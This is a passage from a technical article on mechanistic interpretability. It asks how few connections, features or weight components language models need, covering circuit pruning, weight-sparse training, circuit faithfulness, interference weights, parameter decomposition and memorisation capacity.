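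These percentages count connections between components, not weights. The model has 40 layers, each with 40 heads and one feed-forward block. Every component can send its output to the query, key and value inputs of each later head, to later feed-forward blocks and to the final output, which gives 3,872,820 connections. Removing a connection deletes no weights, so a feed-forward block with a single remaining input still uses all of its roughly 212 million weights.

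The removed connections also still carry information. Bhaskar and colleagues pair each prompt with a slightly altered one that has a different answer, and a removed connection carries what its source component produces on the altered prompt. The whole model therefore still processes the altered prompt, and the circuit only has to carry what distinguishes the two prompts. The experiment shows that a small fraction of the connections can carry this difference, but not that a network with only 0.04% of the connections could evaluate the expressions on its own.

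Gao and colleagues give an example of what a search using such pairs can miss. In one of their tasks, a model has to remember whether a variable holds a set or a string. The variable's name is the same in both prompts of a pair, so swapping the model's internal values between them leaves the name intact, and the search misses the part of the circuit that copies it. They therefore use averages over general training text.

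Edge Pruning recovered the correct circuits in two tiny transformers compiled from known programs. But Bhaskar and colleagues warn that a circuit can reproduce a model's outputs perfectly and still misrepresent how the model computes them.

### Training a model with few weights

Circuits in dense models are hard to understand because each neuron connects to thousands of others and often takes part in several unrelated functions. Gao and colleagues therefore trained transformers to work with very few connections, whereas BEST prunes a model already trained with all its weights. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They began with a dense network and gradually kept fewer weights over the first half of training. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

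Most of these models have eight layers and a residual stream of 2,048 numbers. They were trained on Python code written by larger language models. Gao and colleagues then wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible continuations. In one task, for example, the model must choose between a single and a double quotation mark. In another, it must choose between one closing bracket and two, and in a third, between "in" and a colon, depending on whether a loop begins with "for" or "while".

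For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15 nats. At that loss, the right continuation typically gets a probability of e^−0.15, or about 86%. Giving the two possible continuations equal probability would result in a loss of 0.69 nats.

Gao and colleagues use much finer units than Edge Pruning does. A node can be a single neuron, one number in a query, key or value vector, or a point where a block reads from or writes to one position of the residual stream. An edge is one nonzero weight between two nodes. They learn masks over the nodes and then count the edges that remain.

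At any given task loss, the sparse model's circuits had about one sixteenth as many edges as those of a dense model with the same loss on training text. Part of this gap may come from how edges are counted. The masks used to find the circuits remove nodes rather than individual edges, so a dense model's circuit keeps nearly every possible edge between the remaining nodes. Ten inputs feeding ten neurons would have 100 edges in a dense model but might have only 20 in a sparse one.

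Gao and colleagues also tested whether the circuits were necessary. When they ablated a circuit's few nodes and left the rest of the model intact, performance on the task fell sharply.

#### Closing a quotation

The circuit for choosing a quotation mark has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It works in four steps:

1. The embeddings write the two kinds of opening quotation mark to different positions in the residual stream.
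2. Two neurons in the first feed-forward block read those positions. One is positive for either kind of mark, so it detects a quotation. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
3. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key and the second's as its value. The query at the end of the string is always positive, so the head attends to the opening mark and copies its type.
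4. The copied value raises the score of the matching closing mark.

This circuit uses nine of the 41 edges that connect the two neurons and the head's channels to the rest of the network. Gao and colleagues also checked the nodes on general training text, where only some kept exactly the same meaning.

#### Counting brackets

The circuit for closing nested lists led to a testable prediction about the full model. One attention head detects opening brackets and averages this signal over all the preceding tokens. A second head then uses a high average to identify the list as nested.

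An average depends on the number of tokens as well as the number of brackets. If each opening bracket counts as 1, two brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two among 40 give 0.05, less than the 0.1 from one bracket among 10. A long nested list should therefore look like a flat one. The unpruned model did fail to close long nested lists correctly, as did dense models of similar ability. Unmatched brackets in a comment before a flat list had the opposite effect and made the model close the list twice.

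This is better evidence than a low task loss, because the circuit predicted errors in the whole model on inputs unlike those in the search. However, Gao and colleagues omitted 59 of the circuit's channels and neurons from their description for simplicity. The six main channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the omitted channels and neurons have another 1,217.

### What weight sparsity costs

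Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of the same ability. Graphics processors are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros break up those blocks.

If the total number of weights stays fixed, setting more of them to zero makes the circuits smaller but the model worse at predicting text. Making the network wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed makes the circuits smaller and improves prediction. But Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep the circuits easy to understand beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Training on more text improved prediction but generally made the circuits larger. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), a summary of the work, says that large parts of the models' computation remain unexplained.

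### Small circuits in existing models

Gao and colleagues also tried to use sparse models to study an existing dense one. They trained a sparse model together with maps, called bridges, that translate its internal activity into the dense model's and back. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other mark. A similar test on line endings had a weaker effect. The dense model evidently uses related information, but the test doesn't show that it computes that information with as few weights.

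*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) approximates a dense matrix W by a product of two sparse matrices, A and B, which avoids training a separate sparse model. Each unit between A and B reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs, so it can serve as a component in a circuit search. The paper uses mean ablation to test the selected units for both sufficiency and necessity.

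In most comparisons, the method's circuits needed fewer edges than circuits from methods that train new units, when the replacements predicted text equally well. The method worked on one matrix at a time in models of up to 27 billion weights, and on all 48 attention and feed-forward matrices of GPT-2 small after some further training. Factoring a matrix exactly into two dense matrices did not give the same advantage, so the gain comes from the sparse connections. The apparent size of a circuit therefore depends partly on the units used to describe the model. In the single-matrix tests, the rest of the network remained intact, so those circuits are not complete subnetworks.

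### Do the circuits show what the model computes?

Researchers often judge circuits by their results alone. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), for example, calls a circuit faithful if the model's score stays close to the original when everything outside the circuit is ablated. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) also requires the circuit to work the way the full model does.

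Drori trained two-layer models on simple stories and looked for the circuits that perform three language tasks. On two tasks, all three sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one. On the third, only two did, and the difference was smaller. Drori counted nodes, so the advantage of sparse models isn't just a result of counting edges. Further tests gave reasons to distrust the circuits, even though they looked easy to interpret.

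#### A task the model never learned

One task was to continue a phrase such as "when leo ran to the beach" with "he" or "she". Drori then made the task nonsensical, so that the correct answer was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. Pruning still found a circuit that was more than 95% accurate, though it needed about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for the real task.

Learning the nonsense rule would not have helped the model in training, so the search must have assembled it from parts that serve other purposes. There are more than 10^87 ways to choose 30 nodes from 10,000, which gives the search many chances to fit a simple rule. Unlike with Wanda, choosing the mask here acted as a form of training. The difference between 10 and 30 nodes still suggests that a circuit's small size is somewhat informative, and it provides a useful baseline for judging other circuits.

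#### Parts that change their function

When the full model predicts a pronoun, one of its attention heads attends strongly to the name, but in the pruned model the same head attends equally to every token. The pruned head still works because its remaining value channels are close to zero except on names. The pruned circuit therefore gives the right answer without the selective attention that the full model uses to find the name.

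Other nodes changed meaning between the full model and the circuit. In a circuit for predicting question marks, one node distinguished questions from statements, but in the full model its value at the end of a sentence did not depend on whether the sentence was a question.

#### The wrong rule

The third test used phrases such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", where the next word should be "him". Drori searched for circuits using only prompts in which the two people had opposite genders. A circuit could then succeed by choosing either the pronoun that matches the first person's gender or the one that doesn't match the second person's. Only the first rule still works when both people have the same gender.

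The full model was right on 89% of the opposite-gender prompts and 81% of the same-gender ones, so it must mainly use the first rule. Its slightly lower score on same-gender prompts means it may also use the second rule to a small extent. Of 100 pruning runs with different random starts, 77 reached the target loss, but many of the resulting circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender prompts because they followed the second rule.

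#### Help from normalisation

The rescaling by normalisation that can look like self-repair after a head is removed also helps pruned circuits, because it can let a few nodes that contribute weakly in the full model determine the answer. When Drori fixed the normalisation at the full model's scale, the circuits became much larger. Fixing the scale made them more reliable on same-gender prompts in one model but less reliable in a smaller one, so it doesn't fully solve the problem. In a related adjustment, Gao and colleagues rescale and shift the pruned model's final scores before measuring its loss, and say it is unclear whether this is justified.

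#### How far the objection reaches

Gao and colleagues hold removed nodes at their average values, but Drori set them to zero because this usually gave smaller circuits. A commenter on Drori's post reported the opposite result from their own experiments. Drori accepts that using averages might have given more faithful circuits, though these would have had about 100 nodes even for matching a pronoun to a name. The experiments therefore don't show that the quotation circuit is wrong, and Drori criticises only the pruning method, not the idea of training sparse models.

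Replacing removed nodes' outputs with fixed averages could still help a circuit perform its task. Gao and colleagues argue that these unnatural values should harm a circuit far more often than help it. That would be reasonable for a circuit chosen in advance, but mask learning searches for combinations that help. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits fail a stricter test, which replaces each removed node's output with its value on other training text.

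The problem also occurs outside sparse models. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, found that scores for circuits depend heavily on seemingly minor details of the ablation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes that different kinds of ablation can yield different circuits for the same model and task.

One proposed remedy is for the researcher to select the parts to keep, then have an optimiser switch the other parts on or off to do as much damage as possible. A circuit that relies on the removed parts cancelling one another in a particular way would fail this test. The optimiser needs limits, because if it could make a separate choice for every input, it could break even a faithful circuit by exploiting random noise.

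Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, train with such an adversary. They split the weight matrices of a four-layer model with 67 million weights into simple components, and train these so that the model needs only a small fraction of them on any one input. The model must still work when the adversary fully or partially ablates the others in any combination. This guards against the accidental cancellations that may explain Drori's nonsense circuit.

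### Explaining single weights over all training text

A task circuit shows what a weight does on one task, but the weight may do something else on other text. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) therefore asked when a weight matters across general text. They set one feed-forward weight to zero, found the tokens whose predictions changed most, and had a language model write up to 100 short programs describing where those tokens occur.

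They scored each description by setting the weight to zero and then restoring it in only some parts of the text. Suppose deleting the weight raises the loss by 0.0010 nats. If restoring it only where the description applies leaves a rise of 0.0002, that restoration recovers 80% of the effect. If restoring it everywhere else leaves a rise of 0.0009, that recovers 10%. The score is 80%, the smaller of 80% and 90% (100% − 10%). A weight passes if its best description scores at least 75% and applies to no more than half of the text.

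The table shows the percentage of nonzero weights that passed. The last column requires a description to hold up reliably over ten new samples.

| Model | Text used to write the description | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

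The 2026 ICML abstract *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* gives rates of 17 to 35% for sparse models and 5 to 9% for dense ones. These ranges match the results from one new sample, but most of the apparent success in dense models disappears in the stricter test. The absolute rates vary by up to 30 points depending on which language model writes the descriptions, although the order of the four models stays the same.

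One weight in Gao and colleagues' model mattered almost only at the words "import" and "from". A neuron in the model responded to numbers in general, but its nine input weights were more specific, with separate weights for one-, two- and three-digit numbers.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim conclude that the great majority of weights in sparse models have an explanation, but they count the weights that are zero, which do nothing. At least 85% of the nonzero weights failed the strict test. Some of these may have a clear function that short programs about nearby tokens cannot describe, such as responding to any mention of a person. Even with a successful description, we know when a weight matters but not what it computes.

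In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights whose deletion changed the loss by at least 0.0001 nats passed the strict test. Very few weights in the dense models had an effect that large, and none in the sample from Pythia-70M did, so there was little to explain. This would be expected if dense models spread most functions over many weights, but a random sample would almost certainly miss something as rare as a super weight.

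### Many small circuits can fill a model

Weights outside the circuit for one task may be essential for another. If each task used a random 0.1% of the weights, the share that at least one of n tasks uses would be

1 − 0.999ⁿ

That is 63% for 1,000 tasks and 95% for 3,000. Real circuits probably overlap more than random ones, so the total would grow more slowly. The two CodeLlama circuits share 653 connections, whereas random circuits of the same sizes would share less than one on average. But both circuits evaluate the same kind of expression, so their overlap is weak evidence of how much circuits for unrelated tasks would share.

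A model can therefore use a tiny circuit for each task and still need most of its weights across all its tasks. When Xu and colleagues pruned Llama-3.1-8B, for instance, it kept most of its commonsense score but lost almost all of its programming ability. Bushnaq and colleagues build the same distinction into their method, which aims to use few components on any one input but requires all the components together to add up to the model's original weights.

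## Counting the connections that matter between interpretable features

Circuits for single tasks don't show how many connections a model uses across everything it does. These connections are hard to count in an ordinary dense model because a weight rarely links two things that a person could name. Interpretability researchers therefore look for features, which are directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to recognisable properties, such as being in the middle of a Chinese text. They then count the connections between features instead of the weights in matrices.

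### How one weight comes to serve several connections

A model can have far more features than its residual stream has dimensions. The features' directions then overlap, because they cannot all be at right angles to one another. Researchers call this superposition. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) point out in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that superposition forces the connections between features to overlap as well.

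Their simplest example has two features that a network must double, with only one dimension to carry both. The network can store the first feature as a positive number and the second as a negative one, so that a single weight of 2 doubles both. Written out as connections between features, that one weight becomes four:

| | To first output | To second output |
|---|---|---|
| From first feature | 2 | −2 |
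| From second feature | −2 | 2 |

The positive connections do the required doubling, and the negative ones are side effects of sharing a dimension. If each output neuron replaces negative values with zero, the side effects don't change the outputs while only one feature is present. When both features are present at equal strength, they cancel in the shared dimension and both outputs are zero. Deleting the stored weight would destroy both functions, so it makes little sense to assign the weight to only one of them.

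Each entry in the table is a virtual weight, the direct effect of one feature on another, computed by multiplying the matrices between them. An interference weight is a virtual weight that superposition creates and that does not improve the model's predictions. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, even a useful virtual weight includes a contribution from every overlapping feature.

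Olah and colleagues trained two small networks to pass 100 features through 20 dimensions, starting from different random weights. The weights for the intended connections were clearly positive in both networks, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. In a harder version with 128 features and 16 dimensions, the two kinds of weight overlapped in size, so no size threshold could separate them. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) ranked the virtual weights of a toy model of this kind by learned importance. Removing the lowest-ranked ones reduced the model's loss.

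In superposition, a weight can serve many connections, but the number of weights still limits how many features a network can compute. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) proves that a network needs at least on the order of m log m weights to compute m features, for a broad class of problems that includes logical operations on pairs of inputs. Representing m features without computing them can take as few as about log m neurons.

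### From 2.9 million weights to 331 million connections

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) of the AI company Anthropic counted such connections in a real but very small language model. They trained a transformer with one layer, a residual stream of 256 numbers, four attention heads and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. They left out normalisation, so that each path through the model is a fixed product of matrices.

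Because single neurons often have several unrelated functions, the team trained a transcoder, a substitute for the feed-forward block that predicts the block's output from 4,096 features, with a penalty that keeps most of them inactive at any one time. They then multiplied out every path between tokens, positions, features and outputs. The direct connection from token i to output j, for example, is

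virtual weight = E_i1 U_1j + E_i2 U_2j + … + E_i256 U_256j

where E is the embedding table and U is the output matrix. Changing one number in a token's embedding therefore changes its direct connections to all 4,096 outputs.

There are six families of connection. Their sizes follow from the dimensions of the model, with 4,096 tokens and 1,024 positions giving 5,120 inputs.

| Connection | Calculation | Virtual weights |
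|---|---|---|
| Input to output, directly | 5,120 × 4,096 | 21.0 million |
| Input to feature, directly | 5,120 × 4,096 | 21.0 million |
| Feature to output | 4,096 × 4,096 | 16.8 million |
| Input to output, through attention | 4 × 5,120 × 4,096 | 83.9 million |
| Input to feature, through attention | 4 × 5,120 × 4,096 | 83.9 million |
| Input to input, deciding where each head attends | 4 × 5,120 × 5,120 | 104.9 million |
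| Total | | 331.4 million |

The model itself has 2.88 million weights, so there are 115 virtual weights for every stored one.

### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues score each virtual weight in two ways. Its effectiveness is an estimate of how far the model's output probabilities would shift without it, in either direction. For a weight w that leads straight to an output token, the formula is

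effectiveness = ½ × w² × average of s² × p × (1 − p)

where s is the activity of the source and p is the probability that the model gives to the target token. The first part resembles the square of Wanda's score, which also multiplies a weight by the size of its input. The factor p(1 − p) adds whether the target is a plausible next token at all.

Suppose a virtual weight of 4 leads to a token with probability 0.00001, and a virtual weight of 1 leads to a token with probability 0.3. With s equal to 1, the first weight has an effectiveness of 0.00008 nats and the second 0.105 nats, so the smaller weight is more than 1,000 times as effective.

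Helpfulness measures whether the shift improves predictions:

helpfulness = average loss without the weight − average loss with it

A positive value means the weight helps. Most weights help on some tokens and hurt on others, so establishing even the sign of the average can take a lot of text. The team used a billion tokens to estimate the helpfulness of a random sample of weights.

#### Completing ACETYLCHOLINE

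The model can complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE" by predicting "E" after the token "IN". Three paths contribute to the score of each possible next token. The direct path from the current token and its position gives its highest score to "Mrs", attention to "ely", and the feed-forward block to "ATION". The model predicts "E" because only "E" scores fairly well on all three paths.

The largest direct virtual weight from "IN" leads to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Raising the score of a token that never comes next can only lower the probability of the right one, so any effect this weight has is harmful. But the effect is tiny, and the most effective weights from "IN" score about 1,000 times higher on effectiveness. Ranking by effectiveness instead of size puts "T" first and "E" second, and the other top tokens are also plausible endings in capital letters.

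This example doesn't depend on the transcoder, because it involves only tokens and outputs. It shows that a trained language model can contain a large connection with no useful function.

#### Large connections can mislead

Size is sometimes a good guide to which virtual weights matter. For example, the largest virtual weights of a feature that responds to Chinese text lead, as expected, to the Chinese full stop and to the bytes that begin Chinese characters. But a feature for the ends of words in French and other European languages has its largest weights on tokens in Arabic script. Ranking by effectiveness moves those weights down the list, although some harmful weights remain among the helpful ones.

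Two large connections can also offset each other. A feature that marks line breaks in program code receives its largest positive direct weights from token positions. Position also reaches the feature through attention, and the two contributions almost always add up to the same amount, so a token's position has little net effect on the feature. Attention to earlier pieces of code activates the feature, and negative connections from spaces and other whitespace keep it from also responding strongly to those tokens.

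Across the whole model, the great majority of the most effective weights are helpful. In every family, the most effective helpful weight scores at least ten times higher than any harmful one in the sample. Helpful and harmful weights mix in the middle of the range, and those at the bottom have almost no effect.

### Sparse by share, dense by number

Turner and colleagues then removed virtual weights in order, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on new text. The intact model has a loss of 3.38 nats. Removing 45% of the virtual weights raised the loss by 0.00015 nats, and removing 70% raised it by 0.01 nats. Removing the smallest weights first instead raised the loss far more at every level of pruning.

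The table compares the number of remaining virtual weights with the 2.88 million stored weights. The last two rows are based on the estimated helpfulness of 7,765 randomly sampled weights.

| Virtual weights kept | Share | Number | Multiple of stored weights | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 331 million | 115 | 0 |
| All but the least effective 70% | 30% | 99 million | 34 | 0.01 |
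| All but the least effective 85% | 15% | 50 million | 17 | 0.07 |
| Enough for 99% of total helpfulness | 13.6% | 45 million | 16 | Not tested |
| Enough for 90% of total helpfulness | 2.43% | 8 million | 3 | Not tested |

Whether the model looks sparse or dense depends on whether we measure the share of possible connections it needs or their number. Keeping 15% of these connections, called virtual weights, is nearly enough to preserve its predictions, but that 15% is 17 times the number of weights in the original model. When the team kept only 1%, about as many as the original model's weights, the predictions became much worse.

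About 48% of the sampled weights had positive average helpfulness, which would mean 158 million helpful connections in all. But many of the estimates are very close to zero, where chance alone would make about half of them positive. If we count only the weights whose effect is statistically clear, tens of per cent still remain.

The last row of the table is the most promising route to a much smaller description, but it depends on the effects of removing weights being additive. Nobody has tested it on the whole model, because measuring the helpfulness of every virtual weight takes too much compute even for a model this small.

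This does not mean that an engineer could delete 85% of the stored weights. Each virtual weight depends on many stored weights that also contribute to many other connections, so an engineer can't remove it from the real network by itself. The 50 million remaining connections are also not independent, because about 4.5 million learned numbers, some from the model and some from the transcoder, determine them all.

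The count also depends on which features are chosen. Suppose 2,000 tokens can end a word and 2,000 can begin one, and the model has learned that tokens in the second group follow tokens in the first. Connecting every pair takes 4 million virtual weights. A single feature for "the word is finished" would need only 4,000 connections, 2,000 in and 2,000 out. Turner and colleagues suspect that better features would make the model much sparser, to a degree that no better ranking of the existing connections could match.

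Some of the transcoder's features still respond to several unrelated things, and it does not fully reproduce the feed-forward block's output. The team adds the missing part back without scoring it, so the count leaves out some of the model's function. The model has only one layer, so it cannot be used to study how interference builds up when one layer's features feed the next.

### Splitting the weights into parts

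Parameter decomposition, the approach that Bushnaq and colleagues use, avoids choosing the features in advance. It splits the weights themselves into simple parts, only a few of which are needed on any one input. In the first version of the method, from 2025, each part could extend over the whole network. As *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) explains, its successor, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), made the approach more practical with much simpler parts, each confined to one matrix:

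W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each part reads one direction, v, from its input and writes one direction, u, to its output. A matrix can have more parts than it has rows or columns, so the method can separate functions that are in superposition.

Bushnaq and colleagues used parts of this kind when they split up their 67-million-weight model. Of the 38,912 parts they allowed for, 9,972 ended up in use, and an average of 205 of those, or 2.1%, were needed per token. Running the model with only the parts marked as needed for each token raised its loss from 2.71 to 2.94 nats. The original model had reached a loss of 2.94 after about 12% of its training, so the parts left out still contribute something.

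The 2.1% figure refers to parts, not weights. In this model's feed-forward matrices, 3,840 numbers can specify one part, but that part can contribute to all 2.4 million weights in its matrix. The 205 parts needed for one token may therefore involve nearly every weight in the layers. Most of the query and key parts the team examined were spread over all the heads in their layer, which suggests that the head is not always the natural unit to count either.

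#### Six parts or 150

The number of parts needed also depends on how strict the test is. Given "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues found six parts that raise this to 0.895 when all the others are turned off. Four carry information about the princess's gender to the next token, and two respond to the verb and make a pronoun more likely.

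But those six parts don't account for the prediction in the full model. When an adversary switched the other parts on or off in the most damaging combination, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. A search that accounted for such combinations kept 150 parts, and the adversary could then lower the probability only to 0.443. The six parts are enough to produce "her", but they don't counteract other parts of the network that favour different words.

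The same search for "his" after "The prince lost" kept 160 parts. Of these, 95 were also among the 150 kept for the first prompt, at the same positions. As with the two CodeLlama circuits, the overlap is large, but the tasks are also very similar.

#### How stable the count is

Parameter decomposition gives a more stable count than a transcoder. When Bushnaq and colleagues allowed between half and four times as many parts, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, whereas the number of transcoder features in use grew almost in proportion to the number allowed. The counts for parameter decomposition are lower here than the earlier 9,972 because the team used a different threshold for counting a part as in use, so even this method's count depends partly on a definition.

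The split is also not fully reliable, because a more persistent adversary could still find combinations of supposedly unneeded parts that drastically changed the model's output. The team expects better training to reduce this sensitivity.

It is unclear whether the method works on large models. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) note that a weight matrix can usually be split into parts in many ways, and they use the model's internal activity to choose among them. They tested their own method and Bushnaq and colleagues' on one matrix of Gemma-2-2B. They gave a language model five texts, four that activated one part and one that activated a different part, and asked it to pick the odd one out. It succeeded 62% of the time with the new method and 20% with the older one, which is no better than guessing.

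Cao and colleagues found that sparse parts can be easier to interpret. Their results don't show how many parts a large model needs, because the researchers set the average number of active parts at 32 before training.

### How many bits a weight stores

Another approach is to measure how much information the weights hold, without trying to locate it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on invented biographies with random birthdays, universities and employers. The facts follow no pattern, so a model can get them right only by storing them. Models stored about 2 bits per weight after training on each fact 1,000 times, whatever their size or shape. A GPT-2 model stored about 1 bit per weight after training on each fact 100 times.

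Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used strings of random tokens instead. Each token came from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 11 bits of information. They measured how many fewer bits the training strings took up when compressed using the trained model. As they added strings, the total saving rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight.

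The result depends on the task and the training. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports 0.78 bits per weight for small transformers that memorised random labels. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest one-layer model that could perfectly memorise a given set of random facts. They found 2.04 to 2.19 bits per weight for sets of 1,560 facts or more.

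The answer again depends on which weights are counted. The largest set had 49,920 facts of about 14 bits each, or 700,000 bits. The smallest model that learned it had 4,617 weights in its attention and feed-forward blocks. Leaving out the embedding table, as pruning studies commonly do, would give 152 bits per weight, far more than a 16-bit or 32-bit number can hold. The table had 99% of the weights and must have stored most of the information.

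#### What capacity implies for pruning

These measurements limit how concentrated stored facts can be. Allen-Zhu and Li found that models could still hold 2 bits of knowledge per weight when each weight was stored in only 8 bits. If facts filled such a model, no small subset of its weights could contain them all.

Suppose a share q of the weights remains. Each remaining weight holds at most 8 bits, and the choice of which weights to keep can hold some information too. The most that the pruned model could store, in bits per original weight, is

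8q − q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

This reaches 2 bits when q is about 17%. Below that, the network must lose some facts, even if training readjusts the remaining 8-bit weights. If the network stores only 1 bit of facts per weight, the limit is about 8%.

The real limit is probably higher, because trained weights seem to use only some of their available bits. When Morris and colleagues increased the precision of each weight from 16 to 32 bits, capacity rose only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight.

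The calculation applies to models filled with unrelated facts, and nobody knows how close ordinary language models are to that state. Morris and colleagues found that models trained on real text memorise it until they reach capacity, then begin to learn general patterns, which may take far fewer bits to store. That could help explain why BEST's version of Qwen3-8B with 1% of its weights could still predict text to some extent but answered only 1% of factual questions. Even with 16-bit weights, a network that sparse could store at most 0.24 bits per original weight.
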